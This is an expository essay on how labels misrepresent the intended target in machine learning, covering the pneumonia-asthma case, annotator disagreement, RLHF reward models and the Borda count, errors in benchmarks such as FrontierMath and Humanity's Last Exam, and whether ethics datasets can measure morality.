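### When the labels are correct and the target is still wrong

It is harder to notice that a label may be a poor substitute for the goal when the label looks exactly right than when the two plainly differ, as cost and illness do. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, retells a case from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. His team wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients, and used records of which earlier patients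 had died as labels.

Caruana's neural network predicted these deaths well. Its AUC was 0.86, meaning that it rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 86% of the time. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The likely reason, according to doctors, was that they treated asthmatic patients more intensively, often sending them straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. The deaths had been counted correctly, but a hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to admit would have given asthmatics low priority and withheld the care that had been keeping them alive.

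Tal describes a chain of operationalisations that leads from what decision makers want to know to the data they have. Kitchen scales depend on such a chain. The kilogram is defined using physical constants that no kitchen scale could measure, so manufacturers calibrate the scales against a metal weight whose mass approximates the definition. The scales are still useful because people understand how the links in the chain are related.

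Errors can enter a medical dataset at different stages. If a clerk records a positive test as negative, Tal calls it a data acquisition error. If the clerk copies the result correctly but the test missed the disease, the dataset has label bias. Target specification bias is a mismatch between decision makers' definition of the target and the definition used in the labels, and it can remain even when the other two errors are absent. The pneumonia labels, for example, recorded who died under the care each patient had received, whereas the doctors wanted to know who would be in danger if every patient received the same care.

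### Why nobody can record the missing outcome

In the notation that Liu and colleagues use, $D$ is the decision about a patient, $Y(1)$ is what happens to the patient if the decision is yes, and $Y(0)$ is what happens if it is no. Let $D = 1$ mean intensive care. Each patient has both possible outcomes but receives only one kind of care, so the hospital records either $Y(1)$ or $Y(0)$ and never both. A model trained on the recorded outcome $Y$ and the patient's features $X$ learns a mixture:

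$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = P(D{=}1 \mid X)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D{=}1, X] + P(D{=}0 \mid X)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D{=}0, X]$$

Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, and that nine in ten get intensive care. Their recorded death rate will be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If other patients all get ordinary care and 10% of them die, a model that predicts the records perfectly will rank asthmatics as the safer group, although they are twice as likely to die under ordinary care. The 6.5% also holds only while doctors keep treating asthmatics this way, so it will no longer apply once the hospital starts sending them home because of the model.

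Collecting more records from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake, because its doctors would still treat asthmatics differently. To record how asthmatics fare with the same care as other patients, the hospital would have to withhold special treatment from patients who need it.

A model that predicts actual death rates can be accurate for planning but dangerous for deciding whom to admit. A hospital that wants to estimate how many pneumonia patients will die next year, with its usual practices unchanged, should use those rates. One could object that a model that matches the real world is accurate for admissions too, since machine learning was never designed to predict imaginary situations. Tal answers that this confuses the labels with what the decision makers wanted to know.

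Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, routinely deal with targets they can't observe. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from outside influences, and no laboratory has one. Metrologists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal, for instance by varying the density of the atoms and working out what the frequency would be at zero density. They include the remaining uncertainty in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to take a similar approach by saying which conditions should be equal between patients, testing their assumptions about how actual care differs from this ideal, and reporting accuracy with a margin for what they don't know. Tal admits that methods for reporting this kind of accuracy in machine learning are still at an early stage.

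### Five ways the recorded outcome can mislead

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use "target variable bias" as a general name for systematic differences between the outcome people care about, $Y^*$, and its recorded stand-in, $Y$. Here $X$ stands for the information a model has about a person, and $Z$ for information that only the human decision maker has. They distinguish five sources:

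- *Outcome measurement error*: $Y$ is a poor measure of $Y^*$. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show who was arrested again.
- *Intervention effects*: past decisions changed both $Y^*$ and $Y$. A struggling pupil passes because the school gave her a tutor, so pupils like her appear to be at low risk.
- *Selective labels*: $Y$ exists only for some decisions. Nobody can observe whether a defendant would have been arrested again on bail if the judge kept him in jail.
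- *Selection bias*: $X$ or $Z$ influenced past decisions, so the recorded outcomes come disproportionately from some groups. If judges rarely released defendants from one district, the model has few outcomes from there to learn from.
- *Confounding*: $Z$ influenced both the past decision and the outcome. Doctors give a treatment to patients whose heart traces look alarming, and since the traces are not in the dataset, the treatment appears to cause deaths.

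When a decision has no effect on the outcome, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. For example, a moderator's decision to remove a comment doesn't change whether the comment was toxic, although raters may disagree about that. The other four problems arise because past decisions either affected the outcome or determined whether anyone recorded it. Most systems that make decisions about people are susceptible to these four, because such decisions are usually meant to change the outcome.

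### What each correction assumes

Nobody can learn the relation between $Y$ and $Y^*$ from the data alone, because the data contain no values of $Y^*$. Every correction therefore needs an assumption from outside. The pneumonia example shows what these assumptions involve. To estimate the risk of asthmatics under ordinary care, one could look only at the one in ten who received it:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D{=}0, X]$$

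Liu and colleagues set out three conditions for this to work, two of which are consistency and overlap. *Consistency* means that the outcome recorded for a patient who received ordinary care is the one that ordinary care would produce. It is usually paired with the assumption that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, which would fail if asthmatics took the last intensive care beds. *Overlap* means that some patients of every kind received ordinary care. If doctors had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, there would be no cases of asthmatics under ordinary care to learn from.

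*Unconfoundedness* means that, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of care was unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. If doctors kept only the mildest asthmatics on the ordinary ward, the 20% death rate there would understate the risk of treating the other asthmatics on that ward. A randomised trial meets this condition by design. Nobody can fully check it in ordinary hospital records, because they don't show how patients would have fared under the care they didn't receive.

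Guerdan and colleagues list other corrections that researchers have proposed. Several of them appear in the table with the main assumption each one needs.

| Problem | Correction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| $Y$ is a poor measure of $Y^*$ | Combine several different proxies | The proxies' errors are unrelated to one another |
| $Y$ is a poor measure, and past decisions were selective | Use experts' decisions as labels where experts consistently agree | Experts who agree are right |
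| Past decisions were selective | Compare lenient decision makers with strict ones | They differ in how often they say yes |
| Past decisions changed the outcome | Predict the outcome under one named decision | Consistency, overlap and unconfoundedness |
| A hidden factor influenced the decision and the outcome | Use that factor in development, even if the model won't have it in use | Somebody recorded it |

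Many published methods for combining human and machine decisions assume that $Y^* = Y$. The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, makes this assumption easier to question. The test is to imagine a model that predicts $Y$ perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. For the health programme, the remaining concern would have been the person in group B with a need of 9.

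### Is a better proxy enough?

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded optimistically from their work with the manufacturer that "label biases are fixable". Changing the labels had been enough, without a new algorithm or a special fairness technique. For proxies like cost, the 84% reduction is strong evidence that they are right. But they measured success by the number of chronic conditions, and the new target included predicted health, so the model was bound to look better on that measure.

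Chronic conditions are also only a proxy for need, because records include only those a doctor has diagnosed. Suppose doctors diagnose all the conditions in group A but only 80% of those in group B. A programme that admits people with seven recorded conditions would admit members of group B only when they had nearly nine (7 ÷ 0.8 = 8.75). Using chronic conditions as the target would be fairer than using cost but would still favour group A.

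Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that choosing better targets leaves deeper problems in place. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they identified 47 possible applications and studied eight in detail, including the health-cost tool. A mismatch between the target and what people care about is one of seven flaws they describe. They also argue that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that training data rarely match the place of use, and that nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. The other three flaws are unequal performance between groups, the difficulty of contesting a decision, and people changing their behaviour to get a better score.

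They illustrate this with an imaginary American state that drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to applicants with a low predicted risk of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. The state could avoid the proxy by waiting until it had enough accident records. But families would still move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, rejected teenagers would still have no explanation to appeal against, and those who passed might drive less carefully because they now believed they were safe.

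The central disagreement is over whether prediction is enough to make a decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two of whom later worked on the health-cost study, argued in 2015 that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires a forecast of rain but no theory of how umbrellas affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that few social decisions are like this, and that they found none in which one could choose the best intervention without considering its effects. The health programme supports their point. Its organisers wanted to reach the people who would benefit most and assumed that these were the people with the greatest needs. Using illness instead of cost as the target variable gives a better measure of need, but it doesn't test that assumption.

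Wang and colleagues also hold that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid the seven flaws. Their evidence for this broader claim is weaker. They chose the eight cases because the consequences were serious, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail, and for some of the flaws the evidence is only partial or circumstantial. The alternatives have faults too, since the hospital's doctors corrected so little of the disparity. But it is reasonable to ask developers for the evidence, because their algorithms are usually proprietary and outside researchers rarely get the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

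### Judging a system by what it changes

Liu and colleagues propose treating the introduction of a predictive system as a change of policy, judged by whether people fare better with the system than without it. Without it, an organisation would normally rely on staff discretion or fixed rules about who qualifies, so the system has to do better than these.

This can change who should get help. Suppose a care programme has one free place. Without it, patient P has a 60% chance of ending up in hospital, and with it 55%. For patient Q the chances are 40% and 20%. If $Y$ is 1 for a hospital stay and 0 otherwise, the programme can rank patients in two ways:

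$$\text{by risk: } \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] \qquad\qquad \text{by benefit: } \mathbb{E}[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X]$$

The programme would lower P's chance of a hospital stay by 5 percentage points and Q's by 20, so ranking by benefit gives the place to Q, while ranking by risk gives it to P. Even perfect predictions of risk would not show that Q would benefit more, because they contain no information about the programme's effect.

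Liu and colleagues don't think that help should always go to the people who would benefit most. A society may want to help the worst-off first even when they gain less, and risk is often easier to estimate than benefit. They ask organisations to choose openly between ranking people by risk and by benefit. Many systems do neither, because their developers trained them on all past outcomes together, regardless of what help people had received. Such predictions can become outdated when policy changes. If a court has begun to offer services that reduce rearrests, a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk. Liu and colleagues note that two other researchers call these outdated forecasts "zombie predictions".

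Systems judged by their effects have had mixed results. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising scheme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect. An earlier experiment tested a tool that did try to estimate benefit, by suggesting the employment programme that would help each job-seeker most. The researchers gave it to randomly chosen caseworkers, who largely ignored its recommendations.

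## What is lost when judgements become labels

When no existing record, such as a hospital bill or an arrest, closely matches the goal, builders can pay people to judge the examples, as the imaginary newspaper did with its 20,000 comments. This gives the builders more control over what the labels mean. But turning people's judgements into labels takes several steps, and each step can lose some of what those people thought.

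### From a concept to a single label

Somebody first turns the concept into written instructions, such as the newspaper's question whether a comment would make a person want to leave. Annotators then judge the comments, and the engineers combine the judgements on each comment into one label, usually by majority vote.

Language researchers have long argued about how detailed annotators' instructions should be. For inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, some wanted a precise definition that settled how much world knowledge annotators could use. Others wanted annotators to answer as they naturally would, because the aim was to model the inferences people make in practice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, recount that dataset builders have mostly preferred natural answers. Stricter instructions may increase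 agreement, but the labels then depend more on the opinion of whoever wrote the instructions. Agreement doesn't always improve, either. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a study of hate speech in which giving annotators a definition made little difference.

The judgements lose more detail. A person who hesitates and a person who is appalled both answer yes, and either might answer differently on another day. Majority voting then hides how the annotators split:

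| Five annotators' judgements | Share who say "toxic" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 0 no | 100% | toxic |
| 3 yes, 2 no | 60% | toxic |
| 2 yes, 3 no | 40% | not toxic |

A comment that all five annotators call toxic gets the same label as one that only three call toxic. Letting either comment through lowers the filter's score by the same amount, even though the second label would have flipped if one of those three had voted differently. The label also depends on which five people the engineers asked. If 60% of all readers would call a comment toxic, a majority of five randomly chosen readers will call it toxic only about 68% of the time.

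Whether majority voting improves the labels depends on why the annotators disagree. Voting works well when there is one right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. In that case, if each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

### Disagreement that more annotators don't remove

If annotators disagreed about inference only because of mistakes, their judgements of each example should cluster around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five existing datasets. For each pair, 50 annotators used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Removing unreliable annotators and pairs with too few usable ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

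For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model had a single bell curve, the pattern expected if everyone was aiming at the same answer and missing it by varying amounts. The other could use several curves. The researchers then checked which model better predicted the ratings they had set aside. A second cluster that had appeared by chance would not have improved the predictions.

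One curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster. Where the two models differed, the one with several curves nearly always predicted the remaining ratings better. Annotators disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Asking more people would measure such a disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

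Missing context may not explain why the annotators disagreed. In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave people single words, sentences or paragraphs to judge. The average variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They treat this result as preliminary, because long texts are harder to judge and tired annotators give more scattered answers. But tiredness is less likely to produce separate clusters of ratings, and the evidence for these clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

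The new ratings also cast doubt on the published labels. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted the slider ratings into categories like those in the original datasets, the most common answer matched the published label for 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The conversion probably caused some of the mismatches.

### Grading a filter against individual people

When annotators hold different opinions, majority labels can make a filter look much better than its users will find it. Gordon and colleagues measured this with a dataset from Google's Jigsaw of 1.8 million online comments, each rated for toxicity by four to ten annotators. The best published model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5).

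Gordon and colleagues wanted to compare a filter's decisions with each annotator's own opinion, but without mistaking slips for opinions. They defined a person's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times. The dataset included about 100,000 repeat ratings, in which an annotator had judged a comment they had already seen. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability $p$, two of their answers will differ with probability

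$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

so the rate at which people contradict themselves gives an estimate of $p$. Where 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes $p$ about 0.18. Removing the estimated slips turned a six-to-four split on such a comment into roughly two to one. Some of the disagreement was therefore noise, but a large minority still held the other opinion.

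The team then tested a toxicity model with a popular design. Its AUC fell from 0.97 against the majority labels to 0.73 against individual opinions. Its recall, the proportion of toxic judgements it matched, fell from 83% to 50%.

A better model of the majority would barely have helped. Gordon and colleagues calculated that an imaginary filter that always gave the majority's answer would also have an AUC of 0.73 and a recall of about 49%. In other words, about half of the judgements that a comment was toxic came from people whom the majority had outvoted. They ran the same calculation for other tasks, using accuracy:

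| Task | How often the majority's answer matches individual opinions |
|---|---|
| Choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses | 99.7% |
| Naming the object in a small photograph | 91.1% |
| Rating how explicit a web page is | 79.5% |
| Judging whether an article is credible | 62.6% |

A single label therefore summarises judgements of word senses reasonably well but judgements of credibility poorly. The exact figures depend on the method used to estimate slips. One that doesn't need repeat ratings gave the imaginary filter an AUC of 0.81 on the toxicity data. The scores may also overstate how many people would object to a filter's decisions, because someone who wavers between two answers might accept either.

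### How much a model can learn from labels

Once the engineers have thrown away the individual judgements, no training method can get them back from the labels. Let $V$ stand for what people value, $L$ for the labelled dataset and $M$ for the trained model. The mutual information $I(V;L)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the labels reduces one's uncertainty about $V$. If the model learns about $V$ only through the labels, then

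$$V \rightarrow L \rightarrow M \quad \text{implies} \quad I(V;M) \le I(V;L)$$

The data-processing inequality implies that a model that learns about a value only through labels can't contain more information about it than the labels do. Suppose that comments are equally likely to be found toxic by everybody, a narrow majority, a large minority or nobody. Identifying which of these four groups a comment belongs to takes two bits, but the majority label supplies only one, because it shows which side won the vote but not by how much.

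A model can be more accurate than the individual annotators who labelled its training data. The rate at which annotators agree is therefore not a ceiling on a model's performance, though people often treat it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Suppose that each annotator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two annotators will agree 68% of the time. A model that has learned the underlying rule from thousands of their labels will always be right, and will agree with each annotator 80% of the time.

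A large language model doesn't meet the inequality's condition, because it has learned from a huge amount of text before anybody trains it on labels. That text, $T$, contains people's arguments about what is rude, funny or cruel. The limit then becomes

$$I(V;M) \le I(V;L,T)$$

which may be much higher. A chatbot could know from online arguments that people are divided over a joke even if the joke's label is simply "toxic".

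A model that learns from general text before it is trained on labels may still give answers that don't reflect what it has learned. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested one such model, BERT, which had been trained on inference labels. On sentence pairs where BERT's most likely answer matched the majority's, they compared the probability it gave each answer with the share of annotators who chose that answer. The two differed by far more than chance could explain. BERT was sometimes certain when people were split and sometimes uncertain when they agreed. It is small and old by current standards, so later models may do better.

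### Preference data and the Borda count

Developers of chatbots often ask annotators which of two responses they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a number, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high numbers. The number is supposed to represent the response's utility, meaning how much people value it. The usual method assumes that people choose response $a$ over response $b$ with probability

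$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

where $u$ is the utility. This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, and the method looks for the utilities that best fit the comparisons.

The formula gives each response only one utility, although annotators may value it differently. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison. They proved that with hidden context, the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

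The reason lies in how the fitting works. If $p(a,c)$ is the observed share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$, then at the best fit every option satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The predicted total on the left rises with the option's utility, so an option with a higher observed total must get a higher utility. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can assign any utility to any option.

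This can produce a surprising winner. Suppose that annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, and fall into two groups with different utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of annotators | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mean utility | 6.32 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Borda score (sum of shares preferring it) | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |

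A has by far the highest mean utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda score, because everybody prefers it to C. Solving the equations gives utilities of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer B to A 58% of the time, when 60% of them prefer A. A chatbot trained to get the highest reward would produce B.

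C is nobody's favourite, but A would have won if the developers had left C out of the comparisons. The 60% could also have got their way by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's score would then have dropped to 0.8, and A would have won with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

There is a case for B, because it is nobody's last choice, whereas A is the last choice of 40% of the annotators. Some people would also prefer a compromise to a rule that lets strong feelings decide. But developers may think they are maximising average utility when they are using a different rule. The two rules give the same ranking if individual opinions scatter around the average in the same random way for every option. They can diverge when a minority cares much more than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college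 admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few users who need them.

Comparisons between responses don't record how strongly people feel, so no analysis of them can reliably recover average utility. Suppose half of a population values response $b$ 3 units more than response $a$, and the other half values it 1 unit less. On average, $b$ is better by 1 unit. In a second population, half value $b$ 1 unit more and half value it 3 units less, so on average it is worse by 1 unit. Both populations would split evenly between the two responses, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish them.

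Chatbot training differs from the theorem's setting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can give an enormous range of responses and keeps changing as developers collect comparisons. The theorem is better as evidence that fitting a single utility involves a hidden voting rule than as a precise forecast of what any particular chatbot will say.

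### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some labels are mistakes, and these need different treatment from disagreement. Basile, Fell and colleagues point out in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* that many questions have more than one correct answer, and that annotators also disagree about questions that have only one. If people are evenly divided on a comment, an auditor who "corrects" its label does not make it more accurate.

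Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to pick out doubtful-looking labels, then had five people check each one, or each of a random sample for the two largest test sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. The real rates could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the models had not picked out.

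Many of these errors are disagreements. In ImageNet, 2,916 labels failed the check, but most of the five people agreed on a replacement for only 1,428 of them. For another 597, most people thought both the old label and the suggested one were right. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 725 labels failed, and for 552 of these no answer had a majority.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues tested on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, another set of photographs. But on the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had learned some of the datasets' systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled examples became 6% more common in ImageNet's test set, a small classifier, ResNet-18, would overtake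 the larger ResNet-50 when scored on the corrected labels, but not when scored on the original ones.

Even a benchmark written by experts about questions with definite answers can contain many errors. FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, released on 12 June, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore more reliable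 for comparing models than for judging how much mathematics they could do.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents 2,500 questions by subject experts at the frontier of human knowledge. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used one of them and outside experts to check 321 of the chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later ran their own checks and put the error rate at 18%.

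Hurried checking was part of the cause. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. But the builders also selected questions that current models got wrong, which would have concentrated errors anyway. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, which the models never give, and that the models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. If the builders keep only the questions that the models fail, they keep 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Coding benchmarks can have a similar problem when faulty tests reject correct programs.

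### Keeping the disagreement

Auditors can correct a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but when annotators genuinely disagree, the remedy is to keep their individual judgements. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose grading models on how well they predict the full distribution of answers. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, its label becomes 60% toxic and 40% harmless, and a model that is certain of either answer is penalised.

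Estimating the share of readers who find a comment toxic takes many more judgements than giving it a single label. If 60% of readers find a comment toxic, the share in a random group of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and in a group of 50 by about 7. Some builders avoid the expense by dropping the examples on which annotators disagree. Gordon and colleagues object that people will keep posting such comments, so the filter will still have to deal with them.

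Label distributions also do not settle what to do with a comment. A filter may correctly predict that 60% of readers will find a comment toxic, but the newspaper still has to delete it or leave it up, and either choice will go against the opinion of many readers. The editors have to decide what share of readers must object before they delete a comment.

It may also matter who objects. Engineers can predict how an individual annotator would answer from the answers of people with similar opinions, much as a film service predicts its customers' ratings. The newspaper could then see whether a comment upsets mainly the people it is aimed at, even if they are a small minority. Gordon and colleagues used this technique to estimate slips where they had no repeat ratings. They note that it works poorly for people whose opinions don't follow any group's, and when each annotator has rated only a few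 examples. It also can't represent people who weren't among the annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, for example, recruited only from five mainly English-speaking countries.

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a similar remedy for preference data, called distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons between responses, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without indicating to the model which criterion applied. They measured how often each reward model rated a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

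| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one utility per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging responses by the low end of their range nearly halved the jailbreak rate, with a small loss of helpfulness. Judging them by the average of the range did not help, and gave a jailbreak rate of 32.1%. The conflict was sharper in the experiment than in the original data, where the prompts usually revealed which question the annotators were answering. The researchers removed this clue by having a language model relabel half of the comparisons.

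This kind of caution suits requests for dangerous instructions, but it could also let a few people's dislike block a harmless joke. In the example with three responses, judging each by its lowest utility would select B, whose lowest utility is 1, compared with 0.8 for A and 0 for C. Choosing the response that wins every head-to-head vote would select A, and the developers could do this with the comparisons they already have. They could not work out which rule to use by collecting more data from the same annotators.

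## Whether a dataset can encode moral values

A newspaper could in principle ask all its readers whether a comment is toxic and find out what share of them think so. A label such as "wrong" is harder to check. Annotators may agree that a man was wrong to read his wife's letters, but philosophers disagree about whether any fact beyond the annotators' opinions could prove them right or mistaken. Researchers have still collected moral judgements into datasets and graded AI systems on them.

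### Collecting moral judgements

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 English examples. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) calls it probably the most cited dataset for testing the ethical abilities of language models. Three of its five categories are named after families of moral theory. Utilitarians judge actions by everyone's total well-being, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do.

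| Category | What workers wrote | What a model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Reasons for treating somebody differently, and claims about what people deserve | Whether the reason or claim is reasonable |
| Deontology | Excuses for refusing a request, and duties that come with a role | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable |
| Virtue ethics | Scenes in which a character shows some trait | Whether a given trait fits the character |
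| Utilitarianism | Pairs of scenes, ranked by how pleasant they are for the person in them | Which scene is more pleasant |
| Common sense | Actions described by the person who did them | Whether that person was clearly in the wrong |

Most of the examples and labels came from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Other workers then relabelled the examples, and the researchers threw out any with low agreement. The longer common-sense stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of voters agreed.

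The correct answer in ETHICS is the one that nearly all the labellers gave. For utilitarianism, labellers ranked scenes from the viewpoint of a typical American. To test the language model GPT-3 on justice and deontology, the researchers asked it whether "most people" would believe a statement reasonable. ETHICS deliberately excludes moral dilemmas and divisive subjects such as mercy killing. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, also excludes examples on which the labellers were split.

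The Moral Machine experiment, by contrast, consists entirely of dilemmas. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) describes it as an online game about self-driving cars that are about to crash. The player chooses between two outcomes, such as killing the passengers or the pedestrians, or sparing the young or the old. The experiment recorded players' choices and had no answer key. An engineer could turn it into a benchmark by scoring a car's software on how closely its choices match the average player's. The experiment was originally meant only to describe people's opinions, but some of the researchers later proposed using the votes to automate decisions.

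### The argument that no benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that it is impossible to build a benchmark that measures whether an AI system is ethical. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones (the "ground truth"), so an ethics benchmark needs correct answers to moral questions.
2. Philosophers designed moral dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions. The dilemmas were never supposed to supply answers.
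3. Surveys record what people say they prefer, and this doesn't settle what anybody ought to do.
4. Moral questions have correct answers independent of opinion only if moral realism is true. Philosophers dispute this, so researchers can't take it for granted.
5. A high score therefore shows agreement with whoever supplied the labels, and no benchmark measures whether a system is ethical.

The trolley problem illustrates the point about dilemmas. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Some utilitarians would act in both cases, because one death is better than five. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push the man, because that uses him as a means. Most people surveyed say they would divert the trolley but not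 push the man. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem to examine an issue in the abortion debate through a case on which readers had fewer settled opinions. LaCroix had already argued in *A Category Mistake*, a post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), that grading a machine on such cases misuses them.

This is a good objection to a benchmark built from the Moral Machine. But LaCroix and Luccioni go too far when they conclude that dilemmas have no right answer. Utilitarians think the trolley problem has one, and a disputed question can still be answerable. The dispute does prevent an answer key that all sides would accept. The objection also barely applies to ETHICS, which leaves dilemmas out. Its examples assume ordinary circumstances, so breaking into a building counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

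LaCroix and Luccioni are correct that a majority can't make an action right by voting for it. A moral realist could reply that the votes may still be evidence of what is right. Hospitals use radiologists' opinions as labels for tumours because trained people who agree are usually right, and agreement among thoughtful people, or among experts in ethics, might likewise be fallible evidence of moral facts. But a biopsy can show how often radiologists are wrong, and there is no comparable test for moral judgements. Annotators may all share the same mistake, as people in many societies once agreed that slavery was acceptable. A realist can therefore treat a high benchmark score as some evidence of good moral judgement but can't calculate how strong that evidence is.

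People agree widely about everyday cases. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded the examples on which their first labellers disagreed, then had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short common-sense example in the test set. The majority's answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. This agreement shows that the remaining examples are mostly uncontroversial in both groups, but it can't show how much of morality is uncontroversial.

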